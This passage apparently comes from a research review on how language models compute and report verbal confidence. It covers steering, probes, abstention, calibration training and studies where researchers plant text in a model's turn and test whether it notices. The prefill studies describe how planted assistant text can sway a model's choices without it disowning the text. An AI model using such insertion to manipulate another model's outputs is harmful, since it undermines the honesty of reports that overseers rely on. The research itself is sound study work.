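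On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Kim and Kang note that this preference may reflect agreement with the model's own belief instead of authorship. The model may have found the same answer convincing both times without recognising it as its own.

Familiar wording had a similar effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The model gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The main form also matched the model's own correct answers more often (77% against 18%). When correct answers used the alternative form, the model gave them slightly less confidence than plausible wrong answers.

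If a model gives a low confidence score to an answer the experimenter supplied, the experimenter cannot conclude that the content caused the low score. The model might have given the same answer a higher score in wording it would have generated itself.

### Asking models whether they wrote something

A model can react to unfamiliar text without being able to report that someone else wrote it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for both the reaction and the report, using harmless preferences such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They started with 1,527 questions and kept those on which a model made the same choice in all seven rewordings.

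The researchers then planted text in the assistant's turn that argued for one of the choices. This text was a piece of reasoning, the first 25 words or so of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. They checked whether the model's final choice differed from the planted one. In a follow-up, they asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

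Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the planted texts that opposed its preference, depending on the method. It never misidentified its own text as planted, but because it missed most of the planted texts, its balanced accuracy was only 55% to 68%. Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked, and with the most effective version of the question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of planted reasoning.

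Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting that the text was not their own. When Wang and colleagues planted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 departed from it but still claimed to have written it in 28% of trials, and disowned it but kept its choice in 4%. When they planted only the opening words of an answer, the model disowned the words but followed them in 28% of trials, and departed from them without disowning them in 12%.

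An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they departed from it. This partly matches G. and Lindsey's finding that explicit reports of a prefill use a different mechanism from the change in entropy. The reporting mechanism operates only when the model is about to judge whether the text was a prefill.

A model can also correctly disown a message for a trivial reason. In some of the longer tests, the testing software had added hidden tags to the assistant's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them changed the results substantially. A high detection rate is also weak evidence that a model recognizes its own words unless the experimenter tests text the model really wrote. In a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the assistant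 messages, including most of those from its own successful attempts.

A planted confidence score gives a model far fewer clues about whether it wrote the text than 25 words of prose do. "90%" has almost no style, and a model may have no strong preference for 90% over 85%. Models could therefore detect planted preferences more often than planted scores, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Making a planted word seem intended

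When a model labels a planted word as not its own, it could be rereading the conversation to work out what it would probably have said, or comparing the word with a prediction it computed before the word appeared. Changing only the text cannot easily distinguish these, because the same text always produces the same earlier prediction. Lindsey distinguished them by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same.

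The experiment had four steps:

1. The prompt showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.
4. He repeated the test with the activation pattern for "bread" added while the model read the sentence, before the planted word.

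With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 called the word "bread" an accident less often. In some replies, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply treated the word as accidental. He plotted the rates but did not give the numbers in the text. A reply that first claimed the word and later backed away from it did not count as calling it an accident, so the measure does not show that the model firmly accepted every word it claimed.

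Two controls support the idea that the model checks earlier states. Lindsey added the pattern for a different random word, to make sure that the reduction did not come from just any disturbance of the activations. He also added the matching pattern after the planted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say that word, and this did not have a similar effect. If the pattern had simply made the model more favourable to "bread", it should have worked at that point too.

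The effect also depended on the layer (the stage of the network's computation) at which Lindsey added the pattern. It was strongest slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Adding the pattern about two-thirds of the way through, at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect. This suggests that noticing an injected thought and judging whether a word was intended rely on different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions, but many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

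The results do not show which earlier state the model uses. Adding the pattern for "bread" while the model reads a sentence could make it plan to say "bread", but it could also make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that the word looked like a reasonable reply. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence accurately, which helps rule out that the pattern had overwritten the text, but the pattern may still have changed what the sentence meant to the model in a subtler way. He also describes a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting an intention the model had already formed.

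Lindsey's experiments are also limited because each used only one or a few prompt templates, the added patterns may carry meanings beyond the intended word, and training does not include such interventions. Even if the model does use an earlier prediction, this may not meet his requirement that a report come from a representation of the state itself, since a simple check of how likely the word was could produce the same answer.

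The experiment used planted words, and there appears to be no published version with a planted confidence score. Such a test could put "20%" after "Minsk" and ask whether the model meant it. A model that would have written 95% might deny meaning the 20%, but this would only show that it detected an unlikely number. To find out whether the denial depended on an earlier internal state, the experimenter would also have to change that state without changing the text. This would be harder than with "bread", because the experimenter would first have to find the activations that determine the score.

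A planted score close to the model's usual one would be a much harder test. Since models reuse a few round numbers, "95%" would often look like something the model could have written, even on a question where it would have written 85%. The model could therefore accept the score as its own without agreeing that it was right for that answer.

### Confidence after a model sees its earlier answers

In an ordinary conversation, a model keeps reading text it actually wrote. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes the confidence it reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions, followed by four neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" For comparison, each model answered the same questions five times in separate sessions.

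Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points from the first turn to the fifth, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1 points. Only Claude's change was statistically significant. None of the models changed its confidence on factual questions, where it was already close to 100%. Almost all of Claude's decrease came from five open-ended questions, on which its confidence fell by 9.4 points.

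The calibration results are too noisy to be useful. Claude's ECE was 0.352, 0.115, 0.344, 0.076 and 0.320 over the five turns. Gemini's fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second separate sessions, more likely because of the small sample or the grading, especially since some questions had no single correct answer. Harshavardhan interprets the drop as natural improvement, but a model in a new session has no memory of the previous one, so it cannot have improved through practice.

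Even the drop in Claude's confidence does not show that it recognised its earlier answers as its own. One of the follow-up questions asked what it was most and least confident about, which could prompt any reader to look for weaknesses. Harshavardhan also did not test the same conversation with another model's answers in the assistant's turn, so the results do not separate the effect of a model reading its own answers from the effect of a longer discussion.

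## What inside the model produces its stated confidence, and does the model act on it?

Suppose a model has answered "Minsk" and the prompt then asks how sure it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, distinguish two hypotheses about when the model assesses its answer. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, it does so only when it reaches the request, by looking back at the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it does so as soon as the answer appears in the text, and only retrieves the result when it has to write a number. The hypotheses differ on whether asking for a score creates the assessment or reads out one that would have existed anyway.

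Kumaran and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on TriviaQA questions. Their prompt had the following parts, in order:

1. A question and the answer Gemma had given to it earlier.
2. A line break.
3. An instruction to rate the answer using one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
4. The word "Confidence" and a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating.

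When Gemma processes the line break, it has read the question and answer but not the request for a rating, so the request cannot have caused any assessment of the answer present at that point. The researchers compared the line break with the final colon, where Gemma produces the rating, and used the token just after the line break as a control. Gemma's ratings were informative enough to study, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

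### Five ways to interfere with a confidence rating

**Steering** tests whether changing Gemma's activations at the line break changes its stated confidence. The researchers took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance", and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the control token had no effect. The line-break result counts against the just-in-time hypothesis, which predicts that steering there would have no effect. Because all 50 answers were correct, the difference between the groups cannot simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

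Patching tests whether the state at the line break is enough to produce a rating. The researchers replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average over other answers. This removed the information about the specific answer, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, since the model produces its output from that position.

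**Noising** tests whether Gemma's rating depends on the state at the line break. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position with an average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated answers. At the line break, this partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. At the final colon, it disrupted them from about layer 30, and at the control token it again had no effect. Gemma therefore normally uses the state at the line break, but its rating does not depend on it entirely.

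**Swapping** tests whether the line break stores an assessment of the answer or just the answer itself. The researchers moved the activations at the line break from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-rated one. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the shift cannot be due only to inserting activations from another question. The effect peaked at layer 26. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the line break carries information about confidence that can transfer between questions. It could instead carry a simpler property, such as how obscure the topic is, which a swap would also transfer and Gemma would later turn into a rating.

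Attention blocking stops one token position from attending to another. When the researchers stopped the final colon from attending to the question and answer, only about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than when they blocked the control token. The model therefore does not compute its confidence at the final colon directly from the question and answer.

Stopping the colon from reading the line break also had no effect at first, probably because the roughly 100 tokens of instructions between them carried the information. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from reading the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

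### How much the interventions rule out

The experiments make it unlikely that Gemma assesses an answer only at the last moment, but they do not show that it does so only at the line break. With the long prompt, stopping all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When the researchers let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed, so a good deal of information must normally reach the rating by other routes. Some of it could come from tokens in the instructions, which would mean that Gemma assesses the answer partly while it processes the request. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism in their experiments, not the only one.

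Gemma was also reading its answer rather than writing it, and the text before the answer had changed. Gemma had originally answered under a prompt that put the instructions about confidence first, while the rating prompt began by introducing an answer that the model had "previously provided". Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading and writing are equivalent because identical text gives identical activations, but that argument doesn't apply when the text differs. The results show that, in this setting, Gemma assesses an answer when it reads one, before anyone asks for a rating. It is reasonable to infer that it does the same when it answers an ordinary question, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test this.

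### More than token probabilities

The activations at the line break could only encode how probable the answer's tokens were. To check, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations explained another 38%.

Token scores depend on the prompt, which might explain why they were so weakly related to ratings given under another prompt. However, Gemma also rated its answers in the same run that produced them, and the average token probability explained even less of the variation in those ratings (4.9%, compared with 8.4% across the two prompts).

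Steering, patching and noising at the colon before the answer, where Gemma generates the answer's first token, did not affect the ratings either. Kumaran and colleagues therefore think the ratings come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Research on human decisions makes a similar distinction. First-order accounts treat confidence as a direct reading of the evidence that led to the choice, while second-order accounts attribute it to a further process that evaluates the choice and can therefore detect a mistake after the person has made it.

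The 38% figure needs some caution because it comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best. Some of that information may play no part in the rating. The researchers could also read Gemma's confidence from the activations at the control token, where steering did nothing, so being able to read information from a model's activations does not mean that the model uses it.

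Drawing on more than token probabilities also did not make Gemma's second-order ratings better at finding errors. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.71 for the ratings.

### Other prompts and models

Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern when Gemma wrote a number from 0 to 100 instead of a phrase. They also found it in Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had weaker effects, and in Gemma on mathematics problems and MMLU questions. On MMLU, swaps mainly raised low ratings and did less to lower high ones, possibly because Gemma rated most of its answers highly.

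They then tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but noising had no effect. Information about confidence built up over the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, so Magistral could probably recover it from there when the line break was noised. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", which left few low ratings to study.

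The researchers used fixed wordings in all these experiments, so they did not test whether telling a model to sound cautious changes the state at the line break or only how the model turns that state into words. This is worth testing because such instructions change self-reported scores considerably.

### Steering imposes confidence from inside

A steered score is partly imposed, even though the model writes the number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, show how much steering can change the score. They asked three base models to rate their confidence that they could answer a question, without letting them answer it. The table gives average reported confidence on TriviaQA.

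| Model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.5% | 56.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 48.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 60.6% | 67.8% |

The questions were the same in every column, and the models had learned nothing new about them. When steered up, Mistral reported 94.5% because Miao and Ungar had changed its activations. The report depended causally on an internal state, which is one criterion for a genuine assessment. But the change had nothing to do with whether Mistral knew the answers, so it didn't make the report a more accurate guide to that knowledge. Steering can show what produces a score, but researchers need other evidence to show that the score is accurate.

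The two studies also find their confidence directions differently. Miao and Ungar used eleven versions of the prompt, most of which included a note meant to produce a particular level of confidence, and compared the activations behind high and low reports. Their direction may therefore represent how confident the model has been told to sound. Kumaran and colleagues used ratings that Gemma gave without such a note, so their direction is more likely to reflect the model's own assessment.

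### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar also tested whether the models' activations could be used to predict their accuracy. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the share of the model's answers that were right. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of right answers.

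They trained another probe to predict the confidence Qwen reported. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so a cosine this small is not very surprising. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared the ten directions in Qwen's activations that best predicted its accuracy with the ten that best predicted its reported confidence. The average angle between the two groups was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, which is close to the 79 degrees or so expected for random groups.

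Directions at right angles can still give correlated results. On a chart of people's height and weight, the two axes are at right angles, but taller people tend to weigh more. In the same way, if *a* and *c* are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (which records how they vary together), the covariance between the probes' outputs is:

*a*ᵀ Σ *c*

This can be well above zero even when *a*ᵀ*c*, the overlap between the directions, is exactly zero, so Qwen's reported confidence could still be related to its accuracy. The finding suggests only that Qwen does not produce the report by reading the accuracy direction itself.

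Miao and Ungar also asked for confidence and a solution in one prompt. For this test, they measured the directions differently, by comparing average activations for high and low confidence and for high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it asked for both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher reported confidence were associated with lower accuracy. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with the confidence assessment.

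But reasoning can hardly be the direct cause. The prompt told the model to state its confidence before solving the problem, and Miao and Ungar describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If so, the change came from the instruction to solve the problem afterward, or simply from the different wording.

They conclude that poor calibration is a "readout failure", in which the model has the information but does not use it when it writes a score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* takes the same view. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) more cautiously describes the confidence signal in pretrained models as weak.

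To correct the readout, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose a target score for each question, then steered the model to report roughly that number. On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The score is informative because it comes from the probe, but it is imposed, so the improvement does not show that the models could have reported it themselves. The probe also ran before the model answered, so it could not be used to compare Minsk with Vilnius as answers. The probe and steering results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar say it is unknown whether larger models behave the same way.

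### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* let models decline to answer questions, to test whether they act on their confidence. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. The researchers recorded each model's token score for its chosen option, calibrated on other questions, and asked for a confidence rating in a separate call. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

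On the first pass, GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token score from the first pass predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or of its topic and wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its token score was about 77%.

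The researchers tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an option. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. As it abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The swing is large, but it is less informative than it looks because of how the researchers found the steering direction. They compared trials in which Gemma's best answer beat the abstention option by a wide margin with trials in which the margin was narrow, so pushing along this direction favours answering over abstaining almost by design. The study also attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers, but abstention was itself one of the options, so this shift is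 very close to the choice it is supposed to explain. The experiment shows that researchers can control the choice by intervening inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that a separate sense of confidence normally controls it.

In the last phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. If GPT-4o had followed this exactly, it would have switched from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached its own confidence. Instead, its switching point was roughly:

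threshold = 1.80 × token score − 97.6

When GPT-4o's token score was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. It responded to both its confidence and the instruction, but was far more cautious than the instruction required. Gemma hardly responded to the same prompt, abstaining less than 5% of the time at most thresholds, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the 100% threshold. A model may therefore have a usable confidence signal but not act on it unless the prompt is worded the right way.

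Most of these results concern the token score. The models' stated confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers, but in all four models it helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the token score. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

The abstention study found that activations just before the answer predict both scores. This seems to conflict with evidence from Kumaran and colleagues that intervening at that point has no effect on stated confidence, but the two studies used different tasks. When the prompt lists four options, a model can compare them before it answers, while on an open question it has no candidate to assess until it produces one. The abstention study also steered only the choice to abstain and did not test whether steering changed the stated score.

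In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman tested models with games instead of asking them to report their confidence. A model does better in these games if it can judge what it knows. In one, for example, it chooses whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed growing signs of using their own confidence, but the ability was coarse and depended on the context. This fits the results on abstention, where models acted on their confidence with some prompts and largely ignored it with others.

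### Stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness

If stated confidence predicts correctness poorly but helps to predict abstention, it may measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran tested this in the experiment where models rated their confidence in an answer and later either committed to the answer by showing it to a user or abstained. The models gave the rating in a separate call, without knowing that this choice would follow.

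For each score, Kumaran calculated the AUROC for predicting abstention and subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness. A positive difference means that the score predicts the model's later choice to abstain or answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran made this comparison for eight combinations of model and question set, using four models without reasoning.

| Score | Median difference in AUROC |
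|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 0.13 |
| Stated number | 0.20 |
| Token score | 0.018 |

The row for stated numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the numbers were 100. The token score also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did.

The prompt for the later choice warned that some questions had no right answer among the options and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran repeated the test without this warning, the models abstained less often, but stated confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness in nearly every combination.

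Four reasoning models tested on four benchmarks gave similar results. The difference was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, and the median difference was 0.16. These models had their written reasoning in context both when they rated their confidence and when they chose whether to commit. Doubts in that text could have influenced both, so these results are weaker evidence of a shared internal state.

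### Could abstention just be a cut-off on confidence?

The difference in AUROC could arise even if stated confidence measures only the chance of being right. A model could estimate this chance, report it, and abstain whenever it was too low. The estimate would predict abstention very well because it determines when the model abstains, but it would predict correctness less well because even an answer with an 80% chance of being right is sometimes wrong.

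Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to rule it out with a residual analysis. For each combination of model and question set, he used the token score to predict the stated confidence, then subtracted the prediction from the actual value to leave the part that the token score does not explain. He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, this residual would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. The residual for stated phrases predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component related to commitment.

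This argument has a gap. If the model applies its cut-off to the noisy estimate, the noise also affects when it abstains, so the residual should predict abstention. Suppose a model's answers have either a 60% or an 80% chance of being right, and its token scores match these chances exactly. Its stated confidence is either 15 points too high or 15 points too low, and these errors are unrelated to correctness. The four combinations of chance and error are equally common. The model abstains when its stated confidence is below 50%.

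| Chance of being right | Error | Stated confidence | Later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −15 points | 45% | Abstain |
| 60% | +15 points | 75% | Commit |
| 80% | −15 points | 65% | Commit |
| 80% | +15 points | 95% | Commit |

Stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly here (AUROC 1) but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.56. Subtracting the token score from stated confidence leaves only the error in the model's estimate of its own correctness. This error predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. The pattern resembles Kumaran's results, but this model has no separate commitment signal. It acts on its estimate of its own correctness, which has a stable error.

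In several of Kumaran's combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with a lower residual were more often right. He takes this as evidence that the residual is not extra information about correctness. That seems right, but a faulty estimate of correctness could also produce this pattern, for instance if some questions make wrong answers look especially convincing.

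If the models had decided whether to abstain simply by applying a cut-off to the confidence phrases they reported, those phrases would have predicted abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for abstention was at most 0.91, which is the highest AUROC for correctness plus the largest difference between the two AUROCs. The decision to abstain must therefore depend on something besides the reported phrase, although that could be a more precise internal version of the same estimate.

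### The state behind the later choice

Kumaran looked for such a state in Gemma 4 by applying a linear probe to its activations at the token immediately after the answer, before the prompt asking whether to commit. The probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the stated phrase, stated number and token score combined. Probes for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options appeared, the AUROC was 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the later choice appeared after that point.

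The directions for commitment and correctness were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. As with Miao and Ungar's results, the small cosine is weak evidence by itself, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.66 suggests that Gemma's state after answering is more closely related to whether it will stand by the answer than to whether the answer is right.

Along the commitment direction, Gemma's answers fell into two fairly distinct clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma later abstained. Kumaran describes this as a nearly categorical signal, which would be hard to explain if the model stored only a graded estimate of correctness. However, he trained the probe to separate these two groups, which encourages a gap between them.

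Kumaran then tested whether a direction associated with stated confidence could change whether Gemma abstained. He found one direction by comparing Gemma's activations for high and low stated confidence, found another by doing the same for token scores, and removed the part they had in common. Steering towards low stated confidence along what remained of the first direction made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma rarely abstained anyway. Steering along what remained of the token-score direction also changed the abstention rate. He did not try to separate the two directions in Gemma 3, where they were too similar.

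This is better evidence of a causal link than the steering in the abstention study, because the directions came from trials in which the model could not abstain. It shows that activity specific to stated confidence can influence the later choice. It does not show whether that activity is a readiness to commit or a faulty estimate of correctness, since either would have this effect.

Gemma's stated score also could not have influenced its later choice, because the prompt for that choice included only the question, the options and its answer. The stated score and the choice seem to depend on a shared internal state, and the model acts on that state whether or not anyone has asked it for a score. An experimenter could test whether the written number has an effect of its own by leaving the model's score in the conversation in some trials and replacing it with another in the rest.

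## Is a score learned from assigned labels still the model's own?

Researchers can train a model to report confidence by assigning a score, or label, to each of many example answers and fine-tuning the model to write those scores. The scores it then gives to new questions are self-reported, but whether they are genuine assessments depends on what the model learned to base them on. It may have learned to report its own certainty, or only to match particular scores to particular kinds of question.

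### Teaching GPT-3 to rate its arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the original GPT-3 to rate its answers to arithmetic questions. GPT-3 finds different arithmetic questions hard than people do, so imitating human confidence would not have worked. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers divided a set of questions, mostly addition and subtraction, into sub-tasks by operation, number of digits and number format.
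2. GPT-3 answered 100 random questions from each sub-task.
3. The share it got right became the label for every answer in that sub-task. If GPT-3 got 61% right, the label was 61% for right and wrong answers alike.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the questions, its own answers and the labels.
5. They tested its scores on two new sets of questions. One involved multiplication and division. The other had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", which GPT-3 found much easier than the training questions.

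The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Squared error is the Brier score times 100, and calibration error is similar to ECE. The last row is for a simple statistical model that predicted GPT-3's accuracy from the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

| Score | Several answers: squared error | Several answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: squared error | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
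|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, after training | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Written word, after training | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Token score, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| P(True), after training | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Same score for every answer | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Difficulty cues only | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |

On questions with several answers, the written numbers were clearly the best, although they were too low on average. On multiplication and division, they were no better than giving every answer the same score, and their calibration error was the highest in the table. The training therefore carried over much better to the first new set than to the second.

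The "words" in the second row were five names, such as "john" and "sam". The names worked slightly better than labels running from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 could not have learned from human writing that "sam" expresses a particular level of confidence, so it must have learned the link during fine-tuning.

### Its own uncertainty, or the difficulty of the question?

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had. They give three reasons. Its written scores correlated only moderately with its token scores across sub-tasks, so it was not simply copying them. The written scores also had lower squared errors than those of the model based on difficulty cues. And GPT-3 did almost as well without fine-tuning when the prompt contained 50 labelled examples, which seems too few to teach it new ways of recognising hard questions across so many tasks.

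The comparison with difficulty cues is weaker than it sounds. Lin and colleagues based it on the version with words, which only narrowly beat the cues on questions with several answers (29.0 against 29.7, where lower is better). The written numbers had a bigger advantage there, but slightly worse calibration on multiplication and division. The statistical model also used only three cues, so GPT-3 may have picked up subtler signs of difficulty from the question without assessing its own answers.

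Training on these labels pushed GPT-3 towards giving every answer in a sub-task the same score. Suppose it answers two questions from the same sub-task and gets one right, so both answers get a label of 50%. Scores of 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would be perfect, but training would push both towards 50%. Lin and colleagues found that as training continued, GPT-3 matched the labels more closely while its scores for individual answers stopped improving or got worse, so they stopped training early. One explanation is that GPT-3 had some information about individual answers, and further training trained it to stop using that information.

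The labels also influenced which numbers GPT-3 wrote. When the researchers trained it on multiplication and division instead, its squared error on questions with several answers rose from 22.0 to 36.3. Because GPT-3 did badly on the new training questions, few labels were above 50%, but it got most of the test questions right. The researchers suspect that it wrote only numbers that had appeared in training.

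### What different labels teach

Later studies used labels that depend on the individual question. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions about capital cities right. When asked ten times for the capital of Belarus, it answers "Vilnius" seven times and "Minsk" three times. The confidence score it learns to write after "Vilnius" depends on the source of the label.

| Source of the label | Target after "Vilnius" |
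|---|---|
| Accuracy on this type of question | 60% |
| Accuracy on this particular question | 30% |
| Agreement among the model's own samples | 70% |
| Reward for calibrated reports | No fixed target; the penalty depends on the score and on whether the answer is right |

Agreement among a model's repeated answers reflects its certainty more closely than accuracy does, and researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answer. However, training on agreement scores teaches a model to be confident in mistakes it makes consistently.

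Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, used both a model's own behaviour and an answer key to set confidence labels. They sampled the model's answers, measured how often the most common one occurred, and used the accuracy observed at that level of agreement as the label. If answers with 70% agreement were right half the time, the label would be about 50%. The answer key determined the numbers, but which answers got higher labels depended on the model's behaviour.

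They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on these labels. On new questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy barely changed, so the rise in AUROC did not come from better answers.

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) labelled each GSM8K question with the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. They trained only the confidence score and left the reasoning and the answer free to change. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

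They also trained a version with random labels. Its ECE was about 0.11, which is about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels but still half its value before training. About two-thirds of the improvement in ECE therefore did not require labels that matched the questions. Random labels could produce this improvement by lowering an overconfident model's scores.

Jang and colleagues also asked for confidence before the model reasoned, and found similar calibration. They conclude that the score reflects internal uncertainty rather than the length or content of the written reasoning. But the model had seen only the question at that point, so it could have been judging how hard the question looked.

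### The pre-registered attempt with Gemma

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* set out to teach Gemma 3 4B to report how often its own sampled answers agree. The study was pre-registered, so its plan and success criteria were public before the results were known.

Gemma answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. Each question's label was based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% if none were to 95% if all were. Despite the study's title, the labels did not measure agreement. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its agreement would be 100%, but the label would be 5%.

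To avoid training Gemma on wrong answers, the original plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the low labels, so Gemma could match most of the remaining labels by always writing 95%. After training, its AUROC on new questions had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and it still gave near-maximum scores 98% of the time, so the attempt failed under the pre-registered rules.

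A later, exploratory analysis repeated the training with the other 893 questions added back. The table compares the results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. In the shuffled version, the labels were randomly reassigned among the questions.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 |
| Original plan | 0.509 |
| All 2,000 questions | 0.774 |
| All 2,000 questions, shuffled labels | 0.501 |

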